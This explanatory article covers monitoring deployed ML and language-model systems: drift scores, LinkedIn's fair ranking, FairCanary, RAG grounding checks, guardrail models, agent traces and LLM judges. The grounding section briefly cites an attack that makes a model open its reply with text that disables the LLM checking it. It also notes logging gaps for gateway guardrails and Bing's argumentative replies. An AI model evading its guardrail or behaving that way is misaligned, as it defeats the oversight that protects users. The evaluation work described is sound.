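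In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They trained small language models on requests from one period, group of users or region. They then tested each model on requests from a different period, group or region and compared its answers with those of a model trained on requests like the ones in the test. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The researchers measured how much the requests had shifted using MAUVE, an embedding-based score on which 1 means that two sets of texts are alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

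| Difference between training and test requests | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate in head-to-head contests was 73%. A model can lose most of its contests while giving only slightly worse answers, so this rate does not measure a fall in accuracy.

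The drift score was a useful guide to change over time. As the gap between training and test grew, the requests changed more and the older model lost more often. The score was a poor guide across different kinds of shift. Requests differed less between user groups than between months, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. The design may explain part of this, because the competing models in the time comparison had also trained on the earlier months, which gave them more in common with the older models. Still, a company that set one alert threshold for all kinds of shift would be taking a risk, because a new group of customers could cause more trouble than a year of gradual change while producing a lower drift score.

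### Fair rankings at LinkedIn

A model can also be unfair without any drift, and fairness can get worse while overall accuracy stays steady. To monitor fairness, a company has to decide what counts as a fair result. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, did this for the LinkedIn tool that recruiters use to search for candidates. They treated everyone who matches a search as the qualified pool, and required the top results to have roughly the same gender balance as that pool. If 40% of the pool are women, then for every k, the first k results must include at least 0.4k women, rounded down. That means at least one woman in the first three results, two in the first five and four in the first ten. The minimum for men is 0.6k, also rounded down.

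Recruiters mostly look at the top of a list, which is why the rule applies at every length. Having 40 women in the first hundred results would be little use if they were all in the last 40 places. The algorithm that LinkedIn chose fills the list from the top. For each position k:

1. Multiply k by each group's share of the pool. Rounding down gives the group's minimum, and rounding up gives its maximum.
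2. If any group is below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are.
3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are below their maximum.

Suppose the model scores every man above every woman. Men take the first two positions. At position 3, the minimum number of women rises to one, so the highest-scoring woman goes there. A man takes position 4, and a woman takes position 5, where the minimum rises to two. Within each gender, people stay in the order of their model scores.

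Geyik and colleagues proved that this algorithm always meets the minimums when there are two or three groups. With four or more it can fail, because several groups may reach a new minimum at the same position. They proved that another of their algorithms, which can rearrange earlier choices, works for any number of groups. LinkedIn chose the simpler one because it was easier to build and, in simulations, kept more of the high-scoring candidates near the top.

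LinkedIn tested the re-ranking algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, giving re-ranked results to a randomly chosen half. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the less well represented gender went from very roughly 77% of its proportional share to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies they received did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the algorithm for all users of the tool.

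The jump to 95% is unsurprising, since the algorithm enforces the same rule that the measure is based on. The messaging results are more informative, because many companies fear that fairer rankings will be worse, and here recruiters contacted about as many people and got about as many positive replies as before. The test didn't measure who was hired, though. The method also doesn't correct for bias in who counts as qualified. If women with the right skills are less likely to list them on their profiles, they will be underrepresented in the qualified pool and therefore in the re-ranked results.

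### Fairness without outcomes or cut-offs

LinkedIn's rule works for ranked lists. Many other fairness measures require a cut-off, such as the score above which a lender approves a loan, and the result can depend heavily on where the cut-off is. Some also require each case's outcome, which brings back the problem of late outcomes. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2021), a project done mostly while Ghosh and Shanbhag worked at Fiddler, introduces a measure called quantile demographic disparity, which requires neither a cut-off nor outcomes.

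The calculation sorts each group's predictions from lowest to highest and divides them into the same number of equal bins, such as ten. The disparity in a bin is one group's average prediction minus the other's. For example, a model might predict salaries that are $5,000 lower for women in the bottom half than for men of the same rank, and $5,000 higher for women in the top half. The overall averages are equal, but with two bins the disparities are −$5,000 and +$5,000.

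Finding the cause takes little extra computation if the company already computes attributions for each prediction. In each bin, the company averages a feature's attributions separately for women and men, then takes the difference. Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the prediction's difference from a baseline that both groups share, so the results for all the features add up exactly to the disparity. The company can reuse the same attributions to compare groups by age, region or any combination. An earlier method had to compute new Shapley values for each comparison, and Ghosh and colleagues report that reusing attributions is at least ten times faster.

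To demonstrate this, Ghosh and colleagues reused the salary formula with 20,000 artificial applicants a day. On day two, a bug recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. The disparity went from $156 to −$8,677, and the attributions correctly pointed to education. Two conventional measures did much worse. The four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the other group's, caught the bug with a cut-off of $200,000 but not with $50,000 or $100,000. The plain difference between the two success rates missed it at all three cut-offs.

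The size of the disparity is puzzling. According to the paper, 20% of applicants have a postgraduate degree, which is worth $20,000, so the bug should have lowered women's average by about $4,000. The demonstration also used a single bin, so it only compared the two groups' averages and didn't test the within-group part of the measure.

FairCanary can also correct a disparity automatically, by giving each member of the disadvantaged group the score of the person with the same rank in the other group. Ghosh and colleagues consider this justified only if bias is the sole reasonable explanation for the gap and affects the whole group equally. In their example, repairing the education field would be better than adjusting scores. They also want companies to keep using measures based on real outcomes, because a disparity measured without them only approximates the actual discrimination.

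### Deciding whether an alert matters

The main objection to all this is that drift need not mean lost accuracy. A lender that starts advertising to wealthier people will see its model's inputs and predictions drift, though the model may be just as accurate for them. Accuracy can also fall without drift. In a recession, borrowers default more often even if their incomes and debts haven't changed. The model gets the same inputs and makes the same predictions, so every drift score stays at zero while the lender's losses grow. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, that drift in predictions does not by itself show worse performance.

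Shanbhag and colleagues reply that a change in predictions can matter even if accuracy holds. If applicants turn out to be safer than expected, a lender may make a whole quarter's loans in a month, which would disrupt its planning. This is a good reason to track predictions, but it doesn't show that drift is a reliable stand-in for accuracy, which is how many users want to use it. One of the thirteen interviewees described drift in predictions as a proxy for performance.

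The other difficulty is that people stop reading alerts. One interviewee expected to be angry about a false drift alert at midnight. Another described an app whose use peaked every weekend, and asked how monitoring could separate this pattern from a real problem. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays would account for the weekly peak, but not for a holiday or a sale. The interviewees knew of no reliable way to tell whether a given drift was cause for concern. They also wanted help finding the cause of drift, and alerts linked to business results so they could judge which were worth acting on.

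Shergadwala and colleagues suggest that users should be able to adjust alert thresholds and record their preferences, and that the system should write reports in plain language. They would leave the decision to retrain a model to people, as the interviewees wanted. The ideas are sensible, but the researchers didn't test them, and they cite work on how badly people can oversee automated systems. Adjustable thresholds also leave a hard part of monitoring to the user. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and found that setting thresholds was one of the main difficulties, and that monitoring still caused extra work and alert fatigue.

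Privacy concerns make it harder to find the causes of alerts. Several interviewees said that clients did not want to send their data to an outside company's servers. Shergadwala and colleagues point out that a monitor can work from a model's logs without running the model. That is true for drift scores, but Shapley values require running the model on many altered inputs, so a client that shares only its logs will get alerts without attributions unless it computes the attributions itself.

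There is little evidence on whether monitoring helps in practice. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine had evaluated monitoring on a live system. Until there is more evidence, a lender would be wise to use drift scores mainly to decide which recent loans to check by hand, and to judge the model by how those loans turn out.

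## Checking a language model's answers

A lender can compare a model's score with what happened once the loan has ended, but a chatbot's answer usually has no later outcome to check it against. The answer is open text, several different answers may be acceptable, and a wrong one can read as smoothly as a right one. Engineers call fluent, made-up answers *hallucinations*. Attributions don't help much, because knowing which words in a question most influenced an answer doesn't show whether the answer is true. Drift scores can show that customers have started asking about something new, but not whether the model answers them correctly.

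Even marking an answer against a known correct one takes some judgement. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of a simple text search marking answers wrongly. The search rejects "August 13, 1896" because the answer key has "13 August 1896", and it accepts a rambling plot summary because the words "the Rings of Power" appear in it. On one set of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 47.6% when marked by text search and 67.5% when marked by a language model. Most of the checks below therefore use one language model to assess another.

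### Rewording the question

Fiddler released Auditor, its open-source testing library, in 2023. Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Auditor* describes how the library uses a second language model to reword a prompt without changing its meaning. Auditor sends the original and the rewordings to the model under test, then compares the answers with the user's reference answer or, if there isn't one, with each other. It then produces a report that highlights the failures. In Fiddler's demonstration on an OpenAI model of the time, only one of five rewordings produced the desired answer.

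The built-in comparison measures similarity in meaning, so it can miss important differences, such as the one between "Take 5 mg a day" and "take 50 mg a day". Without a reference answer, a model that makes the same mistake every time will also look robust. Language models also often give different answers to an identical prompt, so a difference between two answers may not be due to the rewording. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) addresses this last problem by testing whether a change to the prompt alters the answers more than chance would.

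Fiddler seems to have stopped maintaining Auditor, which is now mostly of historical interest. Snyk's *fiddler-auditor* lists version 0.0.5, from November 2023, as the latest release, and Enterprise DNA's *Fiddler AI*, an automatically compiled listing, dates the last code update to March 2024.

### Tying answers to a source

Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024), in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, the survey for their tutorial, list what a company should evaluate before using a language model:

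- truthfulness
- safety, including toxic or violent output
- bias
- robustness and security, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules
- privacy and copyright
- calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy
- transparency about how the model reaches its answers

They discuss grounding at greater length. An answer is *grounded* if documents chosen by the user support every claim in it. This is a different standard from truth. For example, a healthcare company might want its chatbot to rely only on articles the company considers authoritative. An answer that repeats an error from those articles would be grounded, while one that contradicts them with a well-established fact would not.

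The usual way to get grounded answers is retrieval-augmented generation. A company splits its documents into short passages and stores them in a searchable index. For each question, the system finds the most relevant passages, adds them to the prompt and has the model answer from them. The search may miss the right passage, or the model may ignore it, especially if it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Kenthapadi and colleagues describe several ways to get the model to follow the passages. Developers can train the model on passages that deliberately contradict what it learned earlier, so that it learns to follow the documents. They can also generate several answers and keep the one that a checker rates as best grounded, or raise the probability of words that become more likely when the passages are in the prompt. For fields with unusual vocabulary, such as medicine, they can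 train the model on the document collection.

None of these is fully reliable, so Kenthapadi and colleagues also recommend a guardrail that checks each answer before the user sees it. The most common kind uses a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The model checks each sentence of the answer for support in the retrieved passages, which also yields a citation for each claim. It is cheap and fast, but does poorly when the check requires reasoning. Verifying "the patient's latest blood pressure is 130/80" requires finding every reading and working out which came last, and verifying "none of the reviews mention that the breakfast was bad" requires reading every review. A large language model does better on such claims, but is often too slow and expensive to run on every answer.

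The survey leaves some hard problems open. One is what a model should do when the retrieved passages contradict each other, or when they lack the answer but the model may remember it from training. Training a model to ground its answers in the passages can also make the answers less useful, for example by encouraging it to copy passages word for word. The guardrail may also be vulnerable, and Kenthapadi and colleagues cite an attack that gets a model to begin its response with text that disables the language model checking the response.

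### One wrong claim in four

A checker that examines claims one by one still has to combine the results. A common score is the share of claims that the documents support, as Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* describes. Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot retrieves the drug's leaflet:

| Claim in the answer | Leaflet | Supported? |
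|---|---|---|
| The drug treats high blood pressure | Same | Yes |
| Patients take it once a day | Same | Yes |
| It can cause swollen ankles | Same | Yes |
| The usual dose is 50 mg | 5 mg | No |

The answer tells the patient to take ten times the usual dose, yet it gets a decent-sounding score of 3/4, or 0.75. An answer with the right dose and an invented side effect would get the same score. Padding makes the problem worse, because six more true statements about the drug would raise the score to 0.9 while the dose stayed wrong.

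The hospital would do better to block any answer with an unsupported dose, regardless of its average score. It would also need a separate check for omissions, because an answer that leaves out a vital warning can still score 1.

### Whether the documents suffice

When a model answers wrongly from retrieved documents, an engineer needs to know whether to fix the search or the model. Joren and colleagues, including Taly, proposed first checking whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. They call the documents sufficient if a plausible answer follows from them, even if that answer is false. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a company can use it on live questions.

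A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on what causes 404 errors is highly relevant but useless here, while one that mentions room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

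Joren and colleagues automated the check by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, and having it break each question into steps before deciding. The model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. A simpler check, whether the known correct answer appeared in the documents, agreed with the labels 81% of the time.

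They then looked at how models answered the same 115 questions. Human labelers had judged the documents sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Declined to answer, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
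| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

Claude was rarely wrong when the documents were sufficient, so better search would have prevented most of its errors. Gemma got a quarter of the questions wrong even with sufficient documents, and better search can't fix those errors. These are all 2024 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

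Retrieval can also make a model too willing to answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient documents. That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which may well be harder.

Having the model decline to answer whenever the documents are insufficient would throw away many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models were right 35–62% of the time despite insufficient documents. Sometimes they guessed a yes/no question correctly. In other cases they could answer without the documents, or needed them only to fill a gap in what they had learned.

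Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's self-rated confidence. A simple statistical model uses the two to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, and the system declines to answer if that risk is above a chosen limit. A hospital could set the limit low and accept more refusals, while a film recommendation service could set it high. Compared with using confidence alone, adding the label increased the proportion of the system's answers that were correct by 2–10%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset, the gain was a little over five percentage points when the system answered about 70% of questions, or three to four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. For Gemma on the hardest dataset, adding the label brought no improvement.

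Training a model to say "I don't know" worked worse. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the documents were insufficient. On one dataset, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the same data with the original answers had eliminated refusals completely, so the "I don't know" examples only partly offset the drop in refusals caused by training.

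Two of the researchers have since used the sufficiency check to decide when to search again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a doctor who asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the checker identifies the missing information and the system searches the records again for terms such as "rashes". On 824 questions that required combining several documents, Google's system answered 90.1% correctly, even when it also had to choose the right document collection out of four. However, a language model graded the answers, and Google was testing its own product. Searching again is much better than refusing to answer, provided that the missing information exists.

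### Screening answers in live use

A check that takes several seconds is fine before release but annoying in a conversation. Fiddler's solution is a set of small language models, called Centor (formerly Trust Models), trained only to score text. Customers can run them on their own systems, so their data doesn't have to go to an outside model provider. The models return results in under 80 milliseconds and pass unfamiliar inputs to a larger general-purpose model for a second check, according to Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Centor Models*. According to Fiddler AI's *Guardrails FAQ*, the limit is 100 milliseconds, but distance from the server and surges in use can add to the delay.

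Customers use the scores as guardrails. One Centor model rates a text on eleven kinds of risk, including violence, racism and attempts to get round the language model's rules. Another compares an answer with the retrieved documents and gives it a single score from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 counting as unfaithful. In an example from Fiddler AI's *Guardrails*, the answer calls Yorkshire Terriers and Cavalier King Charles Spaniels small breeds of companion dogs. The source text describes both as small, but not as companion dogs. The answer scores 0.194, presumably because of the word "companion", but the score doesn't identify which claim is unsupported. In a long medical answer, a reviewer would have to search for it. Fiddler's detector for personal data, by contrast, marks the exact characters it flags.

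Fiddler doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for the current models. The closest thing is its *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025), the company's own test of the earlier Trust Models. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of bad cases that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect checker scores 1.

| Checker | F1 for unfaithful answers | Response time |
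|---|---|---|
| Fiddler Trust Model | 0.84 | 120 ms |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.80 | 260 ms |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.74 | 165 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge, using Ragas software | 0.74 | 8,200 ms |

Fiddler's model did best, but Fiddler designed the test, and GPT-4o is no longer a strong competitor. In the same analysis, Fiddler advertises response times below 100 milliseconds, but the measured times for its models range from 105 to 120 milliseconds.

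The more serious limitation is that the test data contained equal numbers of good and bad cases. Suppose the 0.84 means that the model catches 84% of unfaithful answers and that 84% of the answers it flags are unfaithful. With equal numbers, it must then wrongly flag 16% of the good answers. Now suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 live answers are unfaithful. The model would catch 42 of them but also flag 152 of the 950 good ones. If a company blocked every flagged answer, nearly four in five of the blocked answers would be good. It could lower the cut-off to flag fewer good answers, but would then miss more of the bad ones.

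### Recording an agent's steps

An agent can go wrong before it writes its answer. If it looks up last year's refund policy, its reply will be wrong even if it follows that policy perfectly. Fiddler and other monitoring companies therefore record a *trace* of the whole task, with a *span* for each step, such as a search or a call to a model. An engineer can then go back through the spans to find the search that returned the old policy. Fiddler can score both whole traces and single spans, and by default it scores all of them instead of a sample. CrowdStrike emphasised this part of the product when it announced the purchase.

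The record can have gaps when a company runs guardrails through a gateway, a separate program between its software and the language model. According to Fiddler AI's *Guardrails FAQ*, Fiddler does not record decisions made through two of the gateways it supports, AgentGateway and Portkey. An investigator would have to look elsewhere to learn that a guardrail had blocked a step.

### How far to trust a language model as judge

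Centor models replace large language models in some checks, but Fiddler and many of its competitors also offer metrics that use large models as judges. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), Murtuza Shergadwala, formerly of Fiddler and now at the software company Workday, tested how consistent such judges are. Shergadwala had language models write performance reviews and career statements, then had four judges answer yes/no questions about the results, covering matters such as word limits, required phrases and tone. Each judge answered the same questions repeatedly and gave a reason each time.

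The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often changed. For example, a judge might pass a review with a 200-word limit every time, but count 155 words in one run and 162 in the next. Shergadwala found that judges gave their most common reason as little as 19% of the time for questions that required counting, 35% to 83% of the time for questions about tone and style, and more than 90% of the time for questions that required finding particular items in the text.

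The 19% figure exaggerates the problem, because the measure treats 155 and 156 words as different reasons even though either count supports the same verdict. The differences matter when a text is close to the limit or when an auditor relies on the stated reason. The 99% agreement doesn't mean that the verdicts were right, since a judge can repeat the same mistake. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, such as word counts, and language models only for questions of meaning. This is easy to do and would eliminate the worst case he found.

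People can provide a standard to compare the judge with, which repeated runs can't. In Shergadwala's study, experts checked that the questions were clear and had a definite answer where one was expected. Joren and colleagues labelled their test cases by hand, which let them measure how often their automatic check was right. A company could do the same with its own traffic, as long as it includes answers that the guardrail passed. If reviewers look only at flagged answers, they will find the false alarms but none of the misses. Finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen passed answers would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of passed answers are wrong.

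That may still be too many for drug doses, which would justify having a pharmacist check every one. People also notice failures that nobody thought to test for. Kenthapadi and colleagues recall that Microsoft added a category of harm to its evaluations, covering disparaging, existential and argumentative replies, only after a New York Times journalist reported a strange conversation with its Bing chatbot.
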